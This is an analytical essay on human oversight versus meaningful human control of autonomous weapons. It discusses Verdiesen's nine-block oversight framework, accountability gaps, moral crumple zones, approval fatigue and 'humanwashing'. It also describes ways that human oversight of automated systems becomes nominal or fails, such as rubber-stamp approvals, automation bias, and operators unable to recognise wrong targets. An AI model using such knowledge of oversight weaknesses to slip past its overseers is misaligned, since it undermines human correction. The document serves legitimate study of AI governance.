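Several official texts rely on the word "oversight", including the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) worry that such texts will turn vague ideas into law, and they try to distinguish oversight from control. They begin with research on company boards, which describes control as the ability to start, limit or stop an action, and oversight as watching over what others do without doing it oneself.

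For AI, Manheim and Homewood propose that control is operational, takes place before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or is a matter of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to prevent the next one. It can be active, as when a team attacks a system before its release to find weaknesses, or passive, as when an alarm alerts a human or a customer appeals against an automated decision. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to control, because someone has to act on what the overseer finds.

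The line is hard to hold in real time. Manheim and Homewood count a person who monitors a running system and steps in as an active overseer, but by their own definition stepping in is control. They discuss a factory in which inspectors reject faulty products. One can describe this as an automated line with separate overseers, or as a single system with humans in the loop, and they leave the choice to management, provided that it states clearly how the supervision works. Bovens draws the boundary elsewhere, because for him control includes laws and regulations:

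| Measure | For Bovens | For Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|
| Software that keeps an aircraft out of a zone | Outside his subject, which is the conduct of people | Control |
| A ministry's regulation on when to use the aircraft | Control, but not accountability | Oversight, as a matter of governance |
| An operator's veto during the flight | Control, but not accountability | Active oversight that triggers control |
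| An inquiry in which the commander must explain a strike | Accountability, and so a form of control | Oversight |

Much of this conflict disappears if we treat control as a power and oversight as an activity. Someone has control to the extent that she can affect what happens. She exercises oversight when she sets limits for someone or something else, monitors how it performs and corrects it. The two often go together, as when an operator watches an air-defence gun and can shut it down, but either can exist without the other. The electronics that regulate a car's fuel injection are under tight control but work much too fast for anyone to oversee. An inspector who examines last year's air strikes takes part in oversight but has no control over them. A weapon might satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing, and so be under meaningful human control, even if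 nobody ever checked what it had done.

Auditing is narrower than oversight. An auditor establishes what happened and compares it with a standard, but somebody must then act on the findings. Having a person present may also contribute nothing to oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the "approval fatigue" of people who answer so many permission requests from AI agents that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Manheim and Homewood say that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined result gives an automated process only a "veneer" of oversight.

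### Preventing harm and putting it right

Verdiesen's case for overseeing weapons relies partly on a claim about AI in general from Taddeo and Floridi's *How AI can be a force for good* (2018), a two-page article in *Science*. They argue that delegating sensitive decisions to AI can have harmful unintended consequences, especially if it leaves no room for human supervision. Their example is COMPAS, an American system that they say discriminated against African-American and Hispanic men in parole decisions. They conclude that robust procedures for human oversight are necessary to "minimize such unintended consequences and redress any unfair impacts of AI".

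The sentence contains two claims. The first is that fewer unintended harms will occur with oversight. This requires someone to notice a problem early enough to stop it, or to learn from one case in time for the next. The second is about what happens to people whom a system has already treated unfairly. The overseer can act after the harm, but must find out who suffered and have the authority to do something for them. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because a court may award damages for a strike it could not have prevented, and an operator may call off a strike without being able to help anyone injured by earlier ones.

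Verdiesen paraphrases the second claim with "compensate", which is narrower than "redress". A prisoner who was wrongly refused parole can get a new hearing, and compensation may be the lesser part of what he is owed. If a weapon has killed someone, a payment to the family and an honest explanation may be all anyone can offer. Redress can therefore help victims of weapons less than victims of most civilian systems, so preventing harm matters more with weapons.

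Taddeo and Floridi say that oversight is necessary, but insufficient if it deals with problems only after they occur, and they ask for techniques to explain AI systems and predict their outcomes. Verdiesen is somewhat more hopeful about reviewing actions afterwards, because actors who explain what they did allow others to learn from their mistakes. The two positions are compatible, but learning from mistakes protects only the people affected by later decisions.

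COMPAS is an awkward example for the preventive claim, because judges and other officials made the decisions, taking the system's risk scores into account. If the scores led to discrimination, they did so with humans in the loop. The example supports a demand for some further check on the scores and on how officials used them, for instance by an institution that could compare the results for different groups, but it does not show that adding a person to the decision would have helped. The article, a short opinion piece, does not test whether oversight achieves either of its aims.

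A year later, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). "Human agency and oversight" is the first of its seven requirements. Under the guidelines, oversight should keep AI from undermining people's autonomy as well as from causing other harm, a purpose missing from Taddeo and Floridi's sentence. The guidelines describe three approaches. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the experts considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and can decide whether and when to use it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) built these three models into a method for assessing the risks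 of AI systems.

To soldiers and diplomats, a human on the loop is someone who can veto each attack, while the European experts' version includes the engineer who changes the design. A human in command resembles the Dutch advisers' "wider loop", and a commander could fill that role for a weapon that nobody can call back. Under the guidelines, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. For a fast weapon, most of the effort would therefore come before anyone uses it.

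### Four borderline cases

Oversight combines setting limits, monitoring, reviewing and correcting. Some arrangements have only a few of these parts.

A soldier fires a homing missile at a tank. The missile needs no further guidance, and the soldier cannot recall it. The next day a board reviews the strike. By the EDPS's definition this is not human oversight, since no operator could intervene, while Manheim and Homewood would call the review passive oversight. Each view is partly right. Nobody oversaw the missile during its flight, but the board does oversee the army's use of such missiles if it can change that use, for instance by tightening the rules or withdrawing the missile from service. It does not if its reports are simply archived. Even a powerful board will usually learn of a new kind of mistake only after it has happened, so this oversight is better at preventing repeated mistakes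 than first ones.

**Auditors without enforcement power.** Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices can usually expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them. Instead, parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency. An auditor who monitors and reviews but leaves correction to others is therefore part of an oversight arrangement if someone with power has to respond to the findings.

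In 2020, Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, which made the oversight symbolic. But lacking that power does not by itself make oversight symbolic, since most auditors lack it too. It also matters whether anyone was obliged to deal with the group's advice. Political pressure from a public outcry led the government to abandon the algorithm's grades within days of students receiving their A-level results.

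A clerk might sign every decision on benefit claims that software has assessed, and never use her authority to refuse. EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make but that in effect come from the system. It cites the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool.

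Frequent agreement is weak evidence, however, because a conscientious clerk would also sign everything if the software made no mistakes. Her signatures alone cannot show whether she would have refused a wrong decision. If she would sign anything, she is not overseeing the software, even though she handles every case. Her signature may even do harm, because it makes her look responsible for decisions she did nothing to shape. Gaube and colleagues warn of this illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm.

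Telling an overseer to check everything may not help. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Those who looked for the system's weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades had a better experience, though the workshops did not establish that they caught more errors.

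**A supervisor who can halt a system but cannot understand it** has the power that the auditor lacks. But Manheim and Homewood say that oversight also requires understanding, because without it the supervisor cannot detect failures. How much she needs to understand depends on the failure. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still pull over when smoke comes out of the bonnet, and she can read her speed from a dial without knowing how the dial works. The supervisor needs a reliable sign that something is wrong, and enough knowledge to recognise it and respond.

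Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX lacked much of this. The aircraft had an automatic system that sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The pilots could override it, but EDPS reports that they hesitated or struggled to do so in an emergency because they had little training and little insight into what the system was doing. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The pilots could at least feel the nose dropping. A supervisor of the road-clearing aircraft may have no such warning, because an attack on a shepherd can look exactly like an attack on a fighter on her screen. She has oversight of faults she can see, such as a course into the restricted zone. But if she cannot tell when the aircraft has chosen the wrong target, her power to halt it gives her no oversight of its targeting.

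## The arguments for replacing control with oversight

Being able to halt an aircraft is of little use to a supervisor who cannot recognise a wrong target, and nobody can halt some weapons at all. Verdiesen therefore proposes requiring human oversight instead of control. In her view, meaningful human control alone will not minimise the unintended consequences of autonomous weapons. She is a lieutenant colonel, according to TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* (2024), and the Royal Netherlands Army supported her research.

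She makes three arguments. First, the word "control" is confusing, because different fields define it differently and the literature on weapons has not produced a consistent concept. Second, control in its usual engineering and military senses is impossible once an autonomous weapon is on its way. Third, holding people accountable takes institutions, which she thinks theories of control neglect. She relies most on the argument from impossibility. It is the only one she repeats in her thesis's formal problem statement, and *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2019) had already based the case on what the word "control" implies.

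### A word with too many meanings

"Control" can mean what a thermostat does to a room's temperature or what a minister does by giving a general orders. Verdiesen argues that a requirement built on a word with such different meanings is bound to confuse people. Heather Roff, who co-wrote the 2016 account of meaningful human control for diplomats, agrees that the debate is confused. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she recalls that Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase, privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. She complains that, ten years on, people keep changing the standard for what counts as "meaningful".

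But Roff wants to keep the term "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate human judgment", which she thinks requires essentially the same thing. American military doctrine distinguishes positive control, the assurance that forces will carry out an authorised order, from negative control, which prevents anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. Both consist of rules and procedures that people follow, and neither requires someone to operate the weapon by hand.

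A word can have different meanings in different fields without causing trouble, as "charge" does for prosecutors and electricians. A treaty could define the sense of "control" that it uses. The harder disagreement is about what to require of humans. Asaro wants a human decision shortly before each attack, while Roorda relies on careful planning, and they would still disagree if both called their requirement "oversight".

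Law also often uses open terms. The law of war forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" relative to the expected military advantage, but sets no numerical threshold. It also requires attackers to take every "feasible" precaution, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof addressed the openness of the term "meaningful human control" in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). According to Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, she discusses both a minimum that any reading of the term must meet and the use of the term itself as a minimum for regulation. States could agree on a minimum and continue to debate how much more to require.

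Someone has to work out what an open term means. Courts, military manuals and decades of argument have done this for "excessive", but nobody has yet done as much for "meaningful human control". Oversight has the same weakness. For instance, the EU's data protection supervisor would not count a review after a strike as human oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would. Verdiesen herself writes that scholars have studied oversight less than control, and that nobody had offered a framework for it.

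She proposes to define oversight and build the missing framework. Defenders of control can do the same for their own term, and several have. Her concept of oversight also combines the engineering, social and institutional perspectives on control, so any confusion about control carries over into it. The variety of meanings is therefore a weak reason to replace "control" with "oversight", though it does justify defining terms carefully.

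### Nobody can stop a launched weapon

If control means the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly, nobody has control over an autonomous weapon after launch. People therefore cannot meet a requirement to control it.

Even if this is true, it does not yet favour oversight. If a car breaks the rule that drivers must be able to brake, we usually keep the car off the road. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic apply the same reasoning to weapons. They want humans to control individual attacks, so they conclude that states should ban weapons that make this impossible. To prefer oversight, one must also believe that armed forces will use such weapons anyway, or that they would be right to. Verdiesen writes that large-scale deployment of AI on the battlefield "seems unavoidable". A reader who thinks a ban is still possible can accept her whole argument about control and support a ban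 instead.

Other writers deny that control requires a chance to intervene. Roff points out, as Horowitz and Scharre do with the example of a thrown rock, that nobody has physical control over a weapon after releasing it. The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a blog post that does not state the organisation's official position, argues that software is a means of human control because people write the instructions that determine when a weapon attacks. On this view, the choice is between a decision that a human makes during the attack and a decision process that humans specified earlier.

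Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, explains how a commander can reduce the risk of mistakes before launching an autonomous weapon. Suppose that a weapon recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but it may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. She can also confine it to one square on the map, program it to switch off after an hour, forbid it to attack anything with certain markings, and require a match from several sensors before it fires.

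Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He argues that control depends on the policy loop, because if it depended on the firing loop, soldiers who lay anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery would have no control over their weapons.

Limiting where and when a weapon operates works well for tanks, because a commander can often predict where bulldozers, which are also heavy and loud, will be. It works less well for the road-clearing aircraft. A shepherd gives off the same heat as a fighter and may carry a stick that looks like a rifle. The commander cannot send the aircraft elsewhere, since its task is to guard this road, and there may be no time when she can be sure that shepherds are away. She still has some control, but her limits do not separate the people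 she wants to attack from the people she must spare.

Verdiesen's argument applies to weapons that an operator can still stop only if something else hinders intervention. The ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, another post on the same blog, describes two possible obstacles. The first is speed, since systems such as Phalanx and SeaRAM, which defend ships against missiles, detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds. The second is that people working with computers tend to rely on quick, automatic reasoning instead of slow, deliberate reasoning, and so pass over doubts and do not look for missing evidence. Understanding is also limited, according to the post, because an AI system can take into account only what someone has turned into data, and even its programmers may be unable to understand its calculations.

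These limits extend Verdiesen's argument to weapons with a working off switch. But they count just as much against oversight by an operator, who has the same few seconds and the same habits of mind. The post itself says that people also trust machines too readily when they review a machine's decisions.

When nobody can intervene, neither live oversight nor live control can prevent harm. Verdiesen accepts this in her simulation of drone oversight, which assumes that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight, for example because of electronic warfare. People set limits before take-off and compare the flight with those limits afterwards. Wood would count setting the limits as control. Verdiesen's proposal adds the comparison, which comes too late to save anyone killed during the first flight.

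### Who answers for the strike

Verdiesen's argument about accountability starts from the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does, because they can predict and control it. But if the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behaviour may depend on experiences that neither could foresee. The maker and user then have too little control to deserve blame for what it does, and the machine cannot deserve blame either.

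Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied this reasoning to weapons in 2007. He asked whom we could justly blame if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a person did it. He argued that the programmer could not predict what the weapon would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

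The argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning in the field. Wood excludes these from his defence of autonomous weapons, and according to a reply to a reader below the first ICRC post, developers would have to restrict what a weapon could learn. Most weapons in this debate do not need to learn during a mission. A commander who launches one of these without knowing how it behaves can be at fault for launching it. A gap may remain if she has taken every reasonable precaution and the weapon still kills a civilian, but this also happens with ordinary weapons, and we usually call it an accident.

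Verdiesen thinks that many scholars who warn of accountability gaps are really writing about blame. She is concerned with accountability in Bovens's sense, which is whether anyone can, and must, explain what happened. Someone can be accountable in this sense without being to blame. For example, a commander might give a full and honest account of a shepherd's death, and the forum might find that nobody was at fault. There would be no accountability gap, even though Sparrow would still have nobody to blame.

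She distinguishes three reasons why nobody might give an account of a strike. A technical gap exists if nobody can retrieve information about why the aircraft fired. Encryption on the drone's computer would have left such a gap after the Zaporizhzhia strike. A socio-technical gap exists if the information is available and an expert could interpret it, but the operator or commander lacks the skill or motivation to do so. A governance gap exists if the commander could explain the strike but no institution presses for an explanation. Engineers can close a technical gap by building in records, and armed forces can train people to read them, but neither measure creates an institution that demands explanations.

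Drones with human pilots provide the best evidence for her view. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported an "accountability vacuum" around targeted killings. States had not disclosed what safeguards they applied or how they investigated wrongful killings, so outsiders could not check whether a killing was lawful. Humans selected the targets and fired the missiles, so by almost any definition they controlled the weapons. Even complete meaningful human control can therefore leave outsiders unable to hold the people who use a weapon to account.

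Engineers face a milder version of the problem. Verdiesen cites Udo Pesch, who argues that they have no clearly defined forum to answer to, because they work partly for the market, partly for the state and partly within science. They rely on codes of conduct that often have little institutional force. The people who decided what the software should count as a threat might therefore never have to explain that decision to anyone, even if a commander has to explain the resulting strike to a court.

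Some theories of control concentrate on one operator and one device, but not all of them ignore institutions. The tracking and tracing conditions can apply to designers, commanders and legislators as well as operators. Santoni de Sio, one of the two philosophers who proposed these conditions, supervised Verdiesen's thesis. Verdiesen concedes in a footnote that the two philosophers' theory is an exception to the narrow view she criticises. She also acknowledges that a later version of the theory lets companies and states have control, but objects that it still leaves out institutions designed to check how a system behaves.

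In her thesis she extends the complaint to three more recent accounts: Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules for a treaty, Umbrello's account of military planning, and the four properties that a group of researchers proposed in 2023. She says all of them deal with the interaction between humans and machines but disregard how institutions supervise it. This seems unfair to Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose rules rely on both international agreement and criminal courts.

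Part of her complaint still holds, because tracing requires a person who understands that others may justly blame them, but not an institution with the power to question that person. An aircraft could satisfy both tracking and tracing in an army that never investigated anything. Oversight, as Verdiesen understands it, adds such an institution, a forum, to control. The forum does not solve Sparrow's problem, because it cannot make it fair to blame someone who could not have known better.

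### The freedom not to shoot

Giving up live control might also lose something that no institution could replace, namely a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that people would have a strong reason to insist on human control even if autonomous weapons obeyed the law of war better than soldiers do. Their reason is that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to, whereas an autonomous weapon uses force to the full extent that the law allows.

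Their best example, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is an episode in George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had the right to shoot him. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he held his fire partly because a man holding up his trousers was so visibly a fellow creature.

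Shany and Shereshevsky base this argument mainly on human choice. As long as a human makes the decision, that person may refuse at the last moment, for a reason nobody foresaw or for no clear reason at all. In their view, this freedom is part of human dignity and keeps some humanity in war. They emphasize choice over compassion, which machines lack, because they know the standard reply that soldiers also feel anger and cruelty, which sometimes lead them to kill civilians.

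Suppose the movement behind the rock comes from a fighter who has fallen asleep in the shade. He is a lawful target, and the aircraft fires. An operator who saw him might have let him sleep. Reviewers the next day would find that the aircraft had complied with the law and with every limit its commander set, so they would have nothing to correct. The commander could program the next aircraft to spare people who are asleep, but that extra rule would not cover the man with the trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore define control narrowly, as a human's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement, which excludes choices made before launch and reviews afterwards.

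Shany and Shereshevsky defend the operator's freedom to spare someone whom the law allows them to kill, but using it can endanger others. The sleeping fighter may wake up and detonate a bomb under the soldiers on the road. An operator with that freedom can also break the law and kill a protected person. If machines did obey the law better, keeping humans in charge would mean that some civilians died so that some combatants might be spared. Shany and Shereshevsky think having that choice is valuable enough to count against the machines even then, but readers who care mainly about the number of deaths will disagree.

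Their argument gives little support to a nominal human veto. An operator who has two seconds to decide, or who approves whatever the software proposes, does not have the freedom Orwell had. If the argument is sound, it favours giving operators more time and information, which is nearly the opposite of replacing live control with reviews.

### Blame and false comfort

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little power over what happened. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France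 flight 447 in 2009, in which the operators' mistakes drew more attention than the design of the equipment they depended on.

An operator can end up in this position whether they are supposed to control a weapon or oversee it, so renaming the job does not help. If anything, "oversight" is the more dangerous title, because an overseer may have fewer means of changing the outcome than a controller while seeming just as answerable for it. Institutions might offer some protection. In describing the governance gap, Verdiesen adds that without an institutional setting, individuals at lower levels have no protection from the decisions and omissions of institutions. A forum that can question the people who bought the software and set the time limit is less likely to hold only the operator responsible, but a forum that can question only the operator will make matters worse.

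Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accuse those who describe AI systems of using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The term is modelled on greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound kinder to the environment than they are. They write about civilian decision-making, for instance in government and health care, but "human in the loop" had a long history in aviation and military research before it came to these fields.

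Part of the trouble, they argue, is that "loop" has two meanings. If a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information and normally need not do anything. In an engineer's control loop, sensor information comes back as an instruction that changes what the machine does. Readers told that a system has a human in the loop may therefore think that person can change what it does, when the person may only be kept informed.

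The law can encourage organisations to add a human to an automated process even if the human contributes nothing. Wilson and colleagues read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as granting some rights only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so an organisation may remove those rights by adding a human. They also cite Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm.

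Their paper does not establish how common humanwashing is. They still want to survey and observe people who work in these loops, to find out how often those people overrule the machine and what they think their job is. But the incentive they describe is clear and would apply to a weapons treaty. A government that must promise either control or oversight will choose whichever promise is easier to keep without changing anything. Either can be kept on paper just as easily, by naming an operator to approve decisions or a body to review them.

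### Moving control to an earlier stage

Several writers share Verdiesen's doubts about focusing on the operator who fires the weapon, but keep the idea of control. In a 2019 article that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, Merel Ekelhof argues that the relationship between human and machine while a weapon is in use is neither the only nor the best place to look for human control, because this focus overlooks ordinary military practice, including how armed forces already choose targets. By the time a pilot releases a bomb on a planned target, other people have usually selected the target, estimated the danger to civilians and chosen the weapon, and they may know more about the target than the pilot does.

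If control is already spread over an organisation, as Ekelhof argues, taking the pilot away removes less of it than one might think. This answers anyone who imagines a lone soldier deciding everything, but it is less reassuring about weapons that search for their own targets. Planners can examine a bridge for weeks before anyone bombs it, but they cannot examine a person behind a rock whom the aircraft has not yet found. Ekelhof's argument shows where in the organisation to look for control, but does not establish whether there is enough of it.

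Others speak of "meaningful human command". The Australian researcher Kate Devitt has developed this idea for operations that are too fast for people to follow, or so slow that no one could stay attentive throughout. She adapts the advance care directive from medicine, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander writing an "advance control directive" would think through a future situation without time pressure and authorise specific actions by an autonomous system in advance. The directive would record who had authorised what, which would help any forum that later examined a strike.

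The comparison is limited because a patient who writes a directive takes a risk with her own body, while a commander's directive decides what may happen to other people. Like any plan, the directive can also deal only with situations that someone thought of. Still, "command" is a rather better word than "control" for what the commander of the road-clearing aircraft does. She gives it a task and limits, as she would a patrol, and then waits to hear what happened.

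Wood makes the boldest claim, that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while it is in flight and no one can intervene. He calls a system "will-extending" if its user understands it well enough to foresee what it will do and set suitable limits. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building where enemies are firing extends his will, although he cannot predict where each fragment will go. If a civilian turns out to be inside, the soldier controlled his weapon but not the outcome, which is true of nearly everything people do.

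A "will-offloading" system has the reverse effect, because its user lets the machine judge. Wood's example is software that recommends targets to a human, who makes every final decision but may defer to the machine through automation bias. Wood therefore thinks such software can create greater moral and legal hazards than an autonomous weapon, whose commander has to think about the whole attack beforehand. Shany and Shereshevsky, by contrast, see an important difference for human dignity between software that supports a human decision and a weapon that attacks by itself. The strength of each position depends on how often operators refuse the software's recommendations. If they almost never do, their freedom not to shoot matters little, and Wood's worry is the more serious one.

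Wood also rejects the tracking condition. He says that he controls the thermostat in his office, although it does not respond to his moral reasons. If a sick colleague visits and Wood forgets to turn up the heating, he still controls the thermostat, and the fault is his. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun and is using it criminally.

Wood's account makes control much easier to achieve, but also much less valuable as a safeguard. Few people who demand meaningful human control over weapons would be satisfied to learn that the man firing into the air has it. Wood is aware that more is necessary, since he assumes throughout that states act in good faith, requires those who use the weapons to be competent, and says that his argument is not a case for deploying them. But somebody has to find out whether commanders are competent and whether states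 act in good faith, so his account of control strengthens the case for oversight.

### Instead of control, or as well?

In her thesis, Verdiesen does not take a single position on whether oversight should replace control. She proposes an "additional perspective" on autonomous weapons, but in the same sentence says it focuses on oversight "instead of" meaningful human control. On the next page she describes her view as both an alternative and a complement. She also twice quotes the claim, from the work that proposed the four properties, that meaningful human control is "necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI", which would mean that oversight cannot replace it.

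These phrases are consistent if she wants oversight to replace control as the central concept, with control kept as a part of oversight. That fits her claim that oversight is broader than control, and the way she builds it out of different kinds of control. On this reading, she disagrees with people who think that a well-informed operator is enough. Her arguments support this narrower claim better than the one the word "instead" suggests.

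The arguments for replacing control with oversight do not support full replacement. The confusion over what "control" means also applies to "oversight". When a launched weapon cannot be stopped, live oversight is as impossible as live control. People can still make choices before launch, and both sides want them to. The argument about institutions shows that control is not enough, which is a reason to add to it.

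Accountability also depends on control. Verdiesen notes that command responsibility applies only to a commander who had "effective control" over the subordinates who committed the crime. To hold a commander responsible for a killing, a court must ask whether she could have prevented it, not just whether she filed her reports.

The difference would matter in a treaty. A state could comply with a treaty that required only oversight by testing the road-clearing aircraft, recording its flights and reporting every strike to parliament, and still let a commander send it out without knowing that shepherds use the road. If the treaty instead required only control, in Horowitz and Scharre's sense, the commander would have to know about the shepherds before she decided, but nobody would have to ask her for an explanation if the aircraft killed one of them.

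## A framework for overseeing autonomous weapons before, during and after use

A treaty could require both that commanders know enough before they launch a weapon and that somebody questions them afterwards. In her Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, Verdiesen tries to work out what armed forces would need to do both. The framework is a table of nine blocks. Its columns are the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment. Its rows, which she adapted from Van den Berg's model of cyberspace, are the weapon itself (the technical layer), the people who work with it (the socio-technical layer) and the institutions that supervise those people (the governance layer). Each block should contain some means of control, so an empty block shows that control is missing at that layer during that period.

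### The nine blocks

Before deployment, institutions decide who is accountable to whom for the weapon's use. Commanders and operators then set limits on the weapon, and they must understand what it can and cannot do to set them properly. The weapon must also be able to accept those limits as input, for example as the boundaries of the area where it may fly.

While the weapon is in use, its operators should be able to follow what it is doing and interact with it. The weapon compares its own behaviour with its goal and corrects any difference, much as a thermostat does. Verdiesen found no mechanism in the academic literature that an institution could use to oversee a system at this stage, so the middle block of the governance layer was empty from the start.

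After the weapon has been used, people need to be able to find out what it did and how it came to do it. Operators rely on this information to account for the weapon's behaviour. A forum must have the power to demand their account and impose sanctions if it is unsatisfactory.

A failure in one block tends to cause problems in others. If an aircraft keeps no record of its flight, its operators cannot account for what it did, and the forum has nothing to examine. The empty block has a similar effect, because without an independent body watching the deployment, a forum cannot confirm the commander's account. Failures in the institutions can also lead to problems with the weapon. If nobody has decided who answers for the road-clearing aircraft, its commander has less reason to find out how often it mistakes a stick for a rifle.

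### What the Dutch armed forces already have

Verdiesen filled in the table with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for ordinary weapons:

| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | Forward air controller | After-action report |
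| Technical | Weapon control status | Guidance, in weapons that have it | Battle damage assessment |

The UN or NATO issues the mandate, which describes the mission's tasks but contains nothing specific about the use of weapons. The rules of engagement build on the mandate and determine the options for the weapon control status, which sets the level of control over a particular weapon. During the mission, a forward air controller, who guides air strikes, can exercise different levels of control over a weapon's release.

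After a strike, a battle damage assessment establishes whether the strike had the intended effect and what other damage it did. The assessment contributes to an after-action report. The Dutch armed forces send such a report through the military police to the public prosecution office each time they use a weapon. This is probably the strongest part of the Dutch system, because a body outside the armed forces receives an account of every strike.

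The block that was empty in the academic literature contains the targeting process, a cycle that staff repeat throughout a mission to plan attacks. It has six phases:

1. The commander sets out the objectives and gives guidance.
2. Staff identify and study possible targets.
3. They analyse which capabilities could produce the desired effect.
4. The commander decides, and assigns forces.
5. The units plan their part and carry it out.
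6. Staff assess the result.

The armed forces run this cycle themselves, and no independent institution monitors it. Soldiers who break the law may have to answer to a military court, but only afterwards.

The evaluation for parliament provides limited oversight. The government publishes it, and it covers the rules of engagement and how many times Dutch forces used their weapons, but a count does not explain individual strikes. A second review follows five years after the mission if the government asks for one. Verdiesen adds that the lessons often fail to reach the next mandate, perhaps because the evaluation is national while the UN or NATO drafts the mandate. At the lower levels, the armed forces control both the evaluation and the rules of engagement, so they can change the rules after reading their own reports.

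### Executive autonomy and the two gaps

To see what changes when the weapon is autonomous, Verdiesen uses an account of autonomy by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. They treat autonomy as a relation between an agent, a goal, and somebody else from whom the agent is independent in pursuing that goal. It therefore makes little sense to call a drone "autonomous" without saying what it is autonomous about and from whom. A drone might be independent of its operator in choosing its route, for example, but not in choosing its destination.

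Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish three kinds of autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy is free to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, one with goal autonomy sets its own goals, and one with social autonomy can carry out its goals without other agents' help. Verdiesen allows even a fully autonomous weapon only executive autonomy.

The scope of executive autonomy depends on how broadly people state the goal. If the goal is to destroy a particular tank, the weapon may choose little more than its route. If the goal is to protect the soldiers on the road, killing three people behind a rock is a means the weapon could choose. A commander can therefore hand over a decision about life and death by giving the weapon a general task, without giving it any goals of its own.

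When a weapon has executive autonomy, the framework's block for operators during deployment is empty, because somebody has specified the goal but nobody controls the particular actions the weapon takes to achieve it. Verdiesen considers it an open question how well operators could supervise even a partly autonomous weapon, given its speed and complexity. She identifies a second gap in the governance layer, where no independent institution monitors the weapon while it is in use.

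She presents both gaps as results of introducing autonomy, but by her own account the second is older, since no independent institution monitors the targeting of ordinary weapons either. Autonomy makes it worse. After an ordinary air strike, a forum can at least question the forward air controller about what he saw and why he released the weapon. If the road-clearing aircraft fires by itself, there may be no such witness, and the forum has to rely on whatever the aircraft recorded.

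In the technical layer, autonomy has the opposite effect. Most conventional weapons are "fire-and-forget" and have no feedback loop after launch, whereas an autonomous weapon keeps adjusting its behaviour to reach its goal. It may therefore be under better control, in the engineering sense, than the weapon it replaces.

### The Glass Box

To fill the two gaps, Verdiesen turned to a method for civilian AI. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to check whether an AI system respects moral values without looking inside it, because the system may be too complicated to explain or its maker may want to keep it secret. The method sets explicit limits on the system's inputs and outputs and checks whether it stays within them.

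The first stage is interpretation, in which people translate a value into norms, and the norms into testable requirements. Suppose a bank uses software to decide on mortgages and wants it to respect privacy. After talking to the people concerned, the bank might adopt the norm of using only personal information that the tax agency already has. The requirement would then be that nobody may enter any other personal data into the system.

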